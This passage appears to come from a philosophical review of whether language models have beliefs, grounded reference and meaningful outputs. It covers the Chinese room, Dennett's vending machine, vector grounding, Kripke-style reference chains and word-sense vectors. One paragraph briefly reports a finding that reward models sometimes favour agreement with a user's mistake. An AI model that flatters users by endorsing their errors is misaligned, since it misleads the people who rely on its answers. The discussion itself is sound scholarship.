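A retest on more recent models supports this explanation. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the first-person task to ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 500 true claims and 500 false ones. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was on average 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower for false claims, and with "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher.

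We should expect this reversal if the models often answer whether the user is right. Someone who doubts a falsehood is right to doubt it, so a model that checks the facts will say yes. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 42.9% of the answers checked the claim itself. When the claim was false, these answers were correct only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other answers.

To test whether checking the claim caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added a reminder that the task was "not fact checking". Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models differed greatly, as these results for "believe" show:

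| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Most of the failures therefore look like misreadings of the question. The question is odd because people seldom state a belief and immediately ask whether they hold it. A human listener might also take it as a request for a second opinion. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, so the size of the problem in those is unknown.

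Success on this task would not establish much either, because a program could get every question right by answering yes whenever the two halves of the prompt matched. Some of the models did something similar, and in 16.8% of the sampled answers the written reasoning only noted that the question repeated the statement. A harder test would be to predict what a person with a false belief will do next, such as which station she will go to if she has the wrong address for the museum. Even that would concern the user's mistakes, while Davidson's condition requires a model to recognize that its own answers could be mistaken.

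### Disquotation and understanding

Field's version of disquotation affects all these tests because it applies only to sentences that the speaker already understands. He held that, for a given speaker, calling a sentence true has the same content as the sentence itself. If the sentence has no content for her, calling it true has none either.

Suppose a woman who knows no Finnish comes across the sentence "Lumi on valkoista". She can copy it into the schema:

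"Lumi on valkoista" is true if and only if lumi on valkoista.

She has followed the pattern, but she doesn't know what would have to be the case for the sentence to be true. If a Finnish friend tells her it is true, she can believe him and say so herself, but she still won't have learned that snow is white. She has the concept of truth because she can use it with English sentences. If she understood every sentence as little as the Finnish one, copying sentences into the schema would never give her the concept.

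Deflationists cannot easily explain a speaker's understanding of English by saying that she knows the truth conditions of English sentences. They have already used the schema to explain "true", and Dummett argued that the schema cannot also explain meaning. Horwich compares this to having one equation with two unknowns. Some philosophers think the two explanations can be combined, but Horwich and Field try to explain meaning through how people use words or the role that sentences play in their thinking.

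A language model might use "true" flawlessly in the burglary test and still understand the sentences no better than the woman understands Finnish. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment extends this possibility to whole conversations. If the model does not understand "The window was open", it does not gain a concept of truth by moving between that sentence and "It is true that the window was open".

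## Intentionality and the contents of a model's internal states

The woman who copied out "Lumi on valkoista" without knowing Finnish wrote a sentence about snow, but only because Finnish speakers use those words to talk about snow. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The ink on a map also has it, since the ink is about Madrid only because people draw and read maps. A Finn's thought that snow is white seems to have original intentionality, meaning that it is about snow without anyone having to interpret it. A chatbot's readers can give its words derived intentionality by reading them as English. It is much harder to say whether any state inside the model is about Madrid independently of its readers.

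Franz Brentano brought intentionality, or aboutness, into modern philosophy in 1874, when he proposed that it separates mental phenomena from physical ones. Aboutness is puzzling because it doesn't behave like an ordinary relation between two things. An ordinary relation, such as kicking, requires both things to exist, but people can think about Atlantis. They can also think of Madrid as the capital of Spain without thinking of it as the city on the Manzanares. Brentano's claim led later philosophers to ask how a purely physical thing, such as a brain, could have states that are about other things and can be wrong about them. Anyone who thinks that a network of numerical weights has states about Spain faces the same problem.

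### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program could never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room where people outside pass him slips of paper written in Chinese. He chooses which characters to pass back by following an English rulebook that identifies them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, he copies out the characters for Madrid without knowing that they name a city.

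Searle later set out the argument in premises, roughly as follows:

1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents, which means that their states are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give anything content.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise, since Searle follows the program as exactly as a computer would and learns no Chinese from it. He could also run a language model, which has no rulebook of characters, by doing the network's multiplications with pencil and paper. Producing one answer would take him many lifetimes, and he would learn as little about Spain from the numbers as he did from the characters.

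Defenders of the systems reply say that Searle is only one component of the room, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. His answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing running inside him does either. The memorized program might write, in Chinese, that it loves opera, while Searle hates opera and doesn't know what he has written. A defender can take this as a sign of two sets of opinions in one body. Searle's ignorance doesn't rule out that the second set belongs to something that understands, though the example doesn't prove that it does.

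According to the robot reply, the computer would understand if someone put it in a robot with cameras and wheels, so that its symbols were connected to things in the world. Searle answered that a man inside the robot's head would receive the camera's signals as more symbols. He added that people who make the robot reply have already accepted his conclusion, because they agree that the program alone isn't enough. He is right, and many of them are happy to accept it. They think the program lacks the right connection between its symbols and the world. Searle thought it lacked the causal powers of the brain, but he never identified those powers, so his view gives no way to check whether a machine has them.

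### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett denied that anything has original intentionality in Searle's sense. In a 1987 essay, he described an American vending machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts it into Q, the machine has made a mistake. Its owner then moves it to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, which also put it into Q. These coins would have counted as fakes in New York, but Q is now the correct response to them, although nothing inside the machine has changed. What Q indicates therefore depends on the job people have given the machine.

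Dennett thought the same was true of human mental states, with natural selection in place of the owner. On his view, nothing else inside the head gives a state a more exact content than its function does. He held that something has beliefs if people can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs. By this standard, a chatbot could believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain in the same sense as a clerk in a tourist office, though the belief would predict the clerk's behavior in many more situations.

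One can object that natural selection doesn't interpret anything. If a frog's state is about flies because of what such states did for the frog's ancestors, its content doesn't depend on an interpreter, so it is original by the usual definition. Ruth Millikan and others explain original intentionality this way, through evolutionary function. Dennett would still disagree with Searle, who thought that people's thoughts have exact contents whatever their history. The comparison suggests a more tractable question about language models, which is whether training gives their states content, as evolution may have done for the frog's, or whether those states only have the jobs people assign them.

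### What would make a state wrong

A state is about something only if it can be wrong about it. Smoke normally comes from fire, but when a chemical reaction produces smoke without fire, the smoke isn't wrong about anything. Philosophers who want to explain content in natural terms therefore have to explain how a state can misrepresent something.

The simplest proposal is causal covariation, on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Fred Dretske developed an influential version in 1981, based on the information a state carries about its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the difficulty with a state that dogs cause. The state should mean dogs, but a blow to the head might also cause it, and it should not mean blows to the head. Millière and Buckner make the same point with a frog whose neural state responds to flies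 and occasionally to bees. If the state represents all its causes, it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. A causal theorist must explain why the state represents flies and not bees.

Many theorists explain what a state represents by its function. A state represents what it is supposed to respond to, and evolution or learning determines what that is. Some neurons in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge in view, and they exist because detecting edges helped animals survive. When one of them fires without an edge, it fails to perform its function and so misrepresents what is in view. A state can have this kind of function even if it is usually wrong. A rabbit's alarm state may usually be a false alarm and still represent a predator, because being eaten is far worse for the rabbit than running away needlessly.

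But it is often unclear which function a state has. The frog's state helped its ancestors catch flies, but it also helped them catch food, by responding to small dark moving things. If its function is to detect small dark moving things, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Function theories also make content depend on history. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the two models would give identical answers, but only the trained one would have states with learned functions.

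Conceptual role theorists extend inferentialism to internal states, which they say get their content from their role in inference. According to Millière and Buckner, Piantadosi and Hill think that language models learn such roles from text. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also recommends this kind of semantics for language models because it ties meaning less directly to the external world.

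But this theory makes error hard to identify. Suppose a model always moves from "the capital of Spain" to "Seville". If all its inferences help determine what it means, then its word "capital" doesn't mean what ours does, and it has made no mistake about capitals. The theorist has to separate inferences that fix meaning from those that only express an opinion, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that.

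A network of inferences could also fit more than one subject. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise a problem similar to the one Russell raised for coherence theories of truth. There are indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, so something other than coherence has to pick out one that suits our world. For example, the names of places in a novelist's invented country might be linked in the same way as the names of places in Spain. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may just be their role in inference.

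*Why machines do not understand* (2023) goes further and calls inferential semantics in a machine "just syntax". It argues that, for people, relations between words come from using language to talk about reality, while a machine has only the relations. This is close to Searle's third premise, which conceptual role theorists already reject, so repeating it won't persuade them. The problem about Spain and the invented country is a better objection, because it arises even if roles do contribute to content.

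These theories matter for experiments on language models. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could test whether a model misrepresents a simple property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". The researchers first train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe classifies this subject as plural, they alter the activations until the probe classifies it as singular, without changing the other information in the activations. If the model now continues with "is", the original state probably caused the error.

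The experiment shows that the state affects the output. To conclude that the state was wrong and not merely different, researchers also have to say what it was supposed to track. In the grammar case, it was plausibly supposed to track the subject's number, because doing so helps a model predict verbs and training therefore favors states that do it. It is less clear that a state is supposed to track Spain's actual capital, because training on text rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true.

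### The octopus and the dictionary

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the speakers. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus might manage small talk but would fail if the other speaker asked how to build a coconut catapult. In their view, the octopus cannot learn meaning because meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and the octopus has access only to the words.

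Language models now often give sensible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore drop the prediction that the octopus would fail such questions, and suppose that the castaways never notice the switch. "Coconut" still seems to mean nothing to the octopus. This version is harder to refute, because no improvement in the replies would count against it. For the same reason, it rests entirely on the reader's intuition about the octopus, as the Chinese room rests on an intuition about Searle.

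Stevan Harnad had raised a similar difficulty in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no language at all tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary with definitions only in Chinese. Each string of characters leads to more characters, and she never gets from any of them to a thing in the world. Harnad thought that early AI programs, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, were in the same position. A language model processes vectors instead of symbols, and its vectors are not arbitrary labels, because words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. But it may still only get from numbers to more numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, and distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding". For the word "Madrid", these would be:

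- Referential grounding: the word or an internal state connects with the city itself.
- Sensorimotor grounding: it connects with sensory or motor states, such as a memory of the traffic on the Gran Vía.
- Relational grounding: it connects with other words, such as "Spain" and "capital".
- Communicative grounding: two people in conversation make sure they both mean the city in Spain and not Madrid, New Mexico.
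- Epistemic grounding: it connects with an entry in a store of information, such as a geographical database.

Harnad's own solution was to ground symbols in perception and action. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a memory of traffic is another representation, so we still need to explain why it is about Madrid. They make the same objection to relational, communicative and epistemic grounding, and conclude that only referential grounding solves the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

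Coelho Mollo and Millière separate sensory data from contact with the world by imagining implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would have far richer data than a language model and would probably talk more convincingly, but it would still be predicting records of other people's interactions with the world, just as a language model predicts their writing. If training on text alone can't make a system's internal states about Madrid, it is not obvious that training on recordings can.

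### Training as a source of function

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing through a suitable causal connection, and if a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to the people who wrote the training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. In a similar way, a language model's states carry information about Madrid because many of the people who wrote about the city had been there or had learned about it from someone who had.

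A follower of Harnad can answer that people learn about uranium through words like "metal" and "rock", which they first connected with things they had seen and touched. A model has no such starting point. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case. The two sides then disagree over whether a recipient that has never referred to anything directly can come to refer through a chain of testimony. A causal theorist can allow this, since the information travels along the chain whether or not the recipient has referred to anything directly, but Harnad's followers are right that the uranium example doesn't establish it.

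The second condition is harder to meet. Next-token prediction gives a model the function of predicting text, and an internal state can help it do that well while being wrong about Spain. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training with human feedback. Companies tell raters to favor answers that are accurate, among other qualities. Whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is accurate depends on Spain, so a state that survives this training because it leads to accurate answers acquires a function that involves Spain. If the same state later leads the model to name Seville as the capital, the state has failed at that function and misrepresents Spain.

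This argument faces the same problem as the frog case. A state that helps produce the answer "Madrid" carries information about Spain, about what people usually write and about what raters approve, and training would have kept it for any of these. If raters mistakenly thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would keep a state that led to "Sydney", and that state's function could hardly be to carry the information that Canberra is the capital. Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models sometimes favor agreement with a user's mistake raises the same doubt.

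The argument is strongest where raters know the answer or can look it up. They then approve "Madrid" because Madrid is the capital of Spain, so a full explanation of why the state survived training has to mention Spain. The argument is also stronger when a program checks the result, such as by testing leap-year code, if the tests are good. So a chatbot's states might be about some subjects and not others, depending on how its developers trained it.

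Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in formal domains such as board games. A model trained only on transcripts of the game Othello developed internal states that matched the positions on the board, and researchers changed its next move by altering those states. The board determines which moves are legal, so a model that predicts legal moves has to track the board. But what people write about Spain depends directly on what they believe, so a model could predict it perfectly by tracking their beliefs, including the false ones.

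A model's states might also track something for which people have no word. Suppose a state responds to the city that people most readily associate with a country. It would give the right capital for Spain but the wrong one for Australia, where that city is Sydney. Researchers who looked only at European countries might report that the state represents capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this kind of possibility seriously because the way models learn is so unusual that the contents of their states may not match human concepts.

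### Text, purposes and borrowed content

Some philosophers accept that a model's states have content but deny that this content is about things in the world, such as cities. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) reports that Ruyant (2026) takes language models to represent a class of appropriate linguistic production, not the world. On such a view, a state could be wrong only by leading to an inappropriate sentence. If everyone in a community wrote that Seville was the capital of Spain, a model that led its users to expect "Seville" in that community's texts would represent its subject correctly.

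This seems the most natural view of a base model, whose training penalized it only for failing to match text. It is less convincing for a chatbot whose raters checked its answers. If we stretch "appropriate" to include being true, a state that tracks which answers are appropriate would also have to track Spain, and Ruyant's view would be much closer to Coelho Mollo and Millière's.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that the purposes of designers, deployers and users determine what a model's internal states represent. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, whatever its training rewarded. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this purpose, even if nobody knows the component exists. The abstract compares this to Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because certain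 minerals in it form structures that resist cracks. The Romans couldn't have known about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so the minerals had the function of forming them. Similarly, a state can have the function of carrying information about Spain's capital even if no engineer has identified it, and it misrepresents if the information it carries is wrong.

The main advantage of this account is that it fits what researchers usually want to know, namely why a chatbot fails at the task people now use it for. It also doesn't require working out exactly what training selected for. But content could change with the user, as in Dennett's example. If a novelist uses the same chatbot to write about an imaginary Spain governed from Seville, the state that leads to "Madrid" no longer performs its function and may no longer represent Spain's capital. And since people's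 purposes supply the content, Searle could accept the account as a description of derived intentionality.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models avoid the grounding problem instead of solving it. They compare two routes to a claim about the world. In the first, a person can interpret what others have written and can also experience the world directly. In the second, a user prompts a trained model and interprets its output. A model has no direct experience, but its training text comes from people who had already connected their words with things, so its outputs are useful to readers who have made the same connections.

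They express the standard for a good answer with sets. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the claims that an ideally well-informed reader could draw from reliable sources, and let P_AI(h) be the claims that a user takes from the model's output. The model avoids hallucination in that situation if:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Under this definition, the sources must support every claim in the output. A claim can therefore be a hallucination even if it is true, and a false claim is not a hallucination if mistaken sources support it. The definition applies to the user's interpretation of the output and doesn't cover whether a state inside the model is in error.

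This is a sensible way to assess a source of information, but it can't show that the model's states lack content of their own. The framework assigns meaning to an output only when the user interprets it, so it leaves no place for content before then. Floridi and colleagues do identify a real difference between people and models, since people can go and look at snow. Whether that difference matters for reference depends on the dispute about uranium, which a definition of hallucination doesn't settle.

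### Understanding that Madrid is the capital of Spain

*Do Language Models Have Semantics* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the positions in these disagreements by whether they attribute semantics to language models in general, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both. It also sorts them by whether the semantics is inferential (how words relate to one another) or referential (how words relate to things). Søgaard then divides the positions that accept reference by whether they place its causes inside or outside the model. These choices allow sixteen combinations, but he has seen people defend only five.

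Bender and Koller deny that any system trained on text alone can learn meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think that such a system can learn inferential roles, and they give reference less importance. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models' words can refer, with more confidence for chatbots than for base models, and explain this partly by causes outside the model. Søgaard prefers a sixth combination, in which both base models and chatbots have inferential and referential semantics, and reference has both internal and external causes. His classification is useful because some of these positions are compatible. Someone can think a base model grasps that "capital" implies "city" and still deny that its words refer to any city. But Søgaard's own position is the most demanding, since it requires an account of reference that works even for models nobody has trained for accuracy.

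To say that a chatbot understands that Madrid is the capital of Spain is to say more than that one of its states has this content. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly make no claim about understanding. A theorist of content would have to add that the chatbot uses the state appropriately, for example to answer questions about embassies or to reject a false claim about Seville. With that addition, the accounts have roughly these requirements:

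| Account | Requirement for understanding | Could a chatbot trained only on text meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Thoughts about Madrid that arise from causal powers like those of a brain | Not just by running a program |
| Dennett | Behavior that people can reliably predict by treating the chatbot as believing it | Yes, if its answers are stable enough |
| Harnad | Words that connect, directly or through other words, with things the system can sense | No |
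| Causal covariation | A usable state that varies with which city is the capital | In part, through what people had written by the end of training |
| Learned function | A usable state that training kept because it carried this information | Plausibly, if training rewarded accuracy |
| Conceptual role | The right inferences, such as that Madrid is in Spain and Seville is not its capital | Largely, if it draws them in different wordings |
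| Users' purposes | A usable state that helps the chatbot answer factual questions by carrying this information | Yes, but the content depends on people |

### Images and tools

Many current chatbots accept images, so Bender and Koller's premise that the system has only had words no longer holds for them. A sceptic can still reply, as Searle did about the robot's camera, that pixels are just more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree that image input doesn't guarantee reference, since a model trained to match pictures with captions might represent only patterns of pixels. On their account, a model can also refer without image input. They see more promise in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, the positions of a robot's joints and the movements it makes. Training keeps some of such a system's internal states because they help it change its surroundings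 in the intended way, which is much closer to the frog's history than training on captioned photographs is.

Search tools can help a model correct a state that has gone out of date, which its fixed weights can't do. If Spain moved its capital to Seville, a model's state could be about Spain and still be wrong. Reynolds uses this kind of case to argue that grounded states alone don't enable a system to detect and repair new errors. For that it needs access to current facts, such as through a search, and it has to revise its answer when the result contradicts it. Running code similarly lets it check whether a program works.

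Tools also make it less clear what has the content. Suppose Spain moved its capital to Seville after a chatbot was trained. If the chatbot searches for the capital, stores the result in a file and reads the file before answering, the new information may never enter the model's weights. The model might still answer "Madrid" without the search, while the whole system correctly answers "Seville". Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content of such a system belongs to the model, to one of its modules or to the whole loop over time.

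## Whether a model's sentences have meaning and can be true

A chatbot's sentence about Madrid could have a meaning even if none of the model's internal states were about Madrid. Even when people write, what a sentence means can differ from what the writer means by it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a text intended for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The doctor meant a school test, but the message still had a meaning the nurse could act on.

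Only something meaningful can be true or false. Suppose an ant crossing a beach happened to trace "Madrid is the capital of Spain". A passer-by could read the trail as English, but it would have no meaning and so could not be true. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is meaningless like the trail or meaningful like a person's text message. Many hold that words have meaning only if a speaker intends something by them, and many also doubt that chatbots have such intentions. If words do need such intentions and chatbots lack them, then a chatbot's answer that Madrid is the capital of Spain is meaningless.

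### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that conclusion. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if their producer has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have intentions of that kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If that is right, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently.

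Pronouns raise a similar problem. Most readers of "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" will picture Maya in her own glasses. Readers who know that Sita has poor eyesight may picture Sita in hers, and other background information could suggest that Maya is wearing Sita's. A person who says this has one of these situations in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model without intentions produces the same words, there is no fact about which situation the words describe.

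Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even an unambiguous sentence depends on the speaker's intentions, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the back of a car. Sita's intention has to determine which variety of English she is speaking. She can't choose freely, since among Canadians in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car. But if she had no intentions, nothing would connect her words with one set of conventions rather than another.

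Speakers don't need to think about conventions while they talk. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention. Sita has one if she says "bat" because of a thought that contains her concept of the animal. They argue that language models lack even an implicit intention.

### How meaningless sentences could be useful

People learn a lot from chatbots, which would be surprising if the outputs meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning. In their example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The user takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading answers her question and might teach her something. In effect, she pretends a competent speaker of English wrote the sentence. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and think she can gain knowledge from it.

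This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the pretence works so often. Someone who read ant trails as English would almost never learn anything about mammals from them. Reading a chatbot's output as English works for a wide range of questions because the model learned from text that people wrote in English to describe the world. So the meaning doesn't seem to come from the reader alone.

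Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version of this idea, citing Lederman and Mahowald as well as Pepp. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing, and a model's outputs might similarly derive their meaning from its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy is meaningful, because the photocopier preserves a text whose author had intentions. But they deny that a model is sensitive to meaning. Suppose people wrote in English*, a language with the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on their writing would plausibly have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English.

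The photocopier would fail this test as well. It responds only to ink, so it would make the same marks if *Silent Spring* were written in English*. The copies would mean something different, but they would still be meaningful. By the same reasoning, a model trained on English* would produce sentences of English*. But a photocopier reproduces a text somebody wrote, while a model often produces sentences nobody has written before, which weakens the comparison. Its defenders have to explain how new sentences can get their meaning from individual words and the grammar that combines them.

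### Peano and the intention to defer

Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) illustrate this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with the example of Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Peano from a single sentence, which claims that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. His claim is about Peano, and it is false because Gödel found the proof. Luke has therefore referred to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word refers to Peano because people passed the name along a chain that began with Peano himself.

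If a model learns from the same sentence and outputs the same claim, its word "Peano" has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the objection that a model trained on text has seen only the forms of words. Those forms came from people who were using them to refer to things, and this history can fix their reference even if the model has no access to it. The ant's trail has no such history. They think the remaining question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. They have no decisive argument that it does, but they think its ordinary way of conversing counts in its favor.

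Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, argued that people who pick up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. For example, a woman who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor when she calls the animal. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention would have to be minimal, since many speakers couldn't describe it. It might be only a general intention to take part in a community's language, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general intention would not settle which kind of bat a speaker means. They add that deferring to others about "Peano" requires first acquiring a concept of Peano, which they think models cannot do.

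Kripke's example does not establish that every user of a name needs such an intention. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that Kripke introduced the requirement to handle people who reuse a name for something new. The aardvark example shows that a decision to reuse a name can break the chain, but the chain might continue by default otherwise. This would be enough for "Peano" in a model's output, but not for "bat", because that spelling belongs to two words with separate histories.

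### Using a language that already exists

Grindrod thinks we shouldn't judge whether a model's words have meaning by whether its internal states do. He doubts that models have contentful states of their own, but people's words depend on an existing language in a way that their thoughts need not. Following Borg, he argues that speakers' intentions may have been necessary to establish the convention that gives "capital" its meaning, without being necessary every time someone follows that convention.

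Grindrod applies two theories of linguistic meaning to models. One is Gareth Evans's, which distinguishes between the producers and the consumers of a name. Producers can recognize the thing it names and add new information about it, as people who live in Madrid can. Consumers rely on information that producers have passed on, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are only ever consumers. Their words can refer to Madrid, but people who deal with the city have to maintain the connection between the name and the place.

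Evans also thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, but Grindrod drops this condition. Evans mainly needed it for names and other expressions with more than one meaning, the cases that Hattiangadi and Schoubye emphasize. Grindrod mentions a possible replacement, Eliot Michaelson's argument that later events can help determine what a word referred to. If a chatbot outputs "bat" and its next sentence is about wings, the word would have referred to the animal. Michaelson's proposal can't help when the output stops after one sentence and nobody replies.

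Ruth Millikan explains meaning by asking why people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence. Declarative sentences have survived because speakers and hearers both benefit when these sentences produce true beliefs. On Grindrod's reading, a particular use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why it occurred there. The function helps to explain a language model's output, because the model has learned a great deal about when people use each word. It doesn't explain an ant's trail that resembles a word by coincidence. A simpler program that chose each word by looking only at the previous one wouldn't have learned enough for its output to be meaningful either. Grindrod's account therefore implies that if the model and the simpler program produced the same English sentence, only the model's would be meaningful, which is hard to accept.

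### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić argue that even a human speaker's intentions don't fix what her words mean. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake. She loses the point because what she said is false, even if everyone realizes she knew the answer. She never intended to use the word "rats", so her intention can't have given the word its meaning.

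Psychologists explain many such slips by how people find words. The thought of a cat activates the entry for "cat" in the speaker's mental lexicon, but it also activates related entries, and sometimes one of those is selected instead. Stone and Stojnić hold that the speaker has used whichever word this process selected, and that the word's meaning comes from its history and the conventions of the language. They agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about Sita, since she presumably selected the entry for the animal. They treat the aardvark's name as a new word with an old spelling, just as "bat" the animal and "bat" the club are separate words.

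Stone and Stojnić also think that rules of language determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two similar things that people did to him. To argue that this connection between the clauses is more than evidence of what the speaker had in mind, they cite an example from Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If listeners were only looking for the most plausible intention, they would take "her" to mean Thatcher. The parallel between the two clauses seems to force the odd reading, as a rule of grammar would.

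If conventions and history give sentences their meaning, meaning is a "low bar", as Stone and Stojnić put it. A chess program makes real chess moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules, and a chatbot can likewise produce real English sentences. So could a much simpler program that stitched together passages from existing texts.

The quiz contestant's slip is a serious problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye because "rats" meant rats, though the contestant had no intention that matched this meaning. They accept that conventions limit what a speaker can mean by a word, but this explains only why "rats" did not mean cats. They can still require at most a general intention to speak English, which is close to the thin intention Mandelkern and Linzen were willing to consider.

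Stone and Stojnić still have to explain what selects one meaning when the conventions allow two. Their rules determine the meaning of the sentence about Phil only once something has settled how its two halves are connected. For a person, something in the process that produced the sentence presumably settles this. So on their account, a chatbot's use of "bat" has a definite meaning only if something in the model selects one of the two words.

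### One vector for two kinds of bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that nothing in the model could do this, because the model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. They use a similar claim against Cappelen and Dever, who propose that a name in a model's output refers to the main causal source of the information the model received with that name. If the model has only one vector for "Muhammad" and the main source of the information received with that name is a famous boxer, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

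The claim is true only of the input embedding, which is the vector that a model looks up for each token before its layers update it. Older systems such as Word2vec used only fixed vectors of this kind. As Grindrod explains, the main operation in a current model's updates, called attention, replaces the vector for a word with a weighted sum:

new vector = sum of (weight × vector) over the words in the context

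As a toy example, suppose each word has two numbers, the first measuring its association with sport and the second its association with animals. Suppose also that the model gives a weight of 0.6 to "bat" and 0.4 to the word before it.

| Phrase | Vector for the first word | Fixed vector for "bat" | New vector for "bat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cricket bat" | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| "furry bat" | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) |

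A real model uses far longer vectors, calculates the weights from the words themselves and repeats the operation in many layers. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Stone and Stojnić explain that training produces such differences because a model predicts the next word better if it separates uses of "racket" near "tennis" from those near "din". They cite studies from 2019 and 2021 as strong evidence that models distinguish word senses this way.

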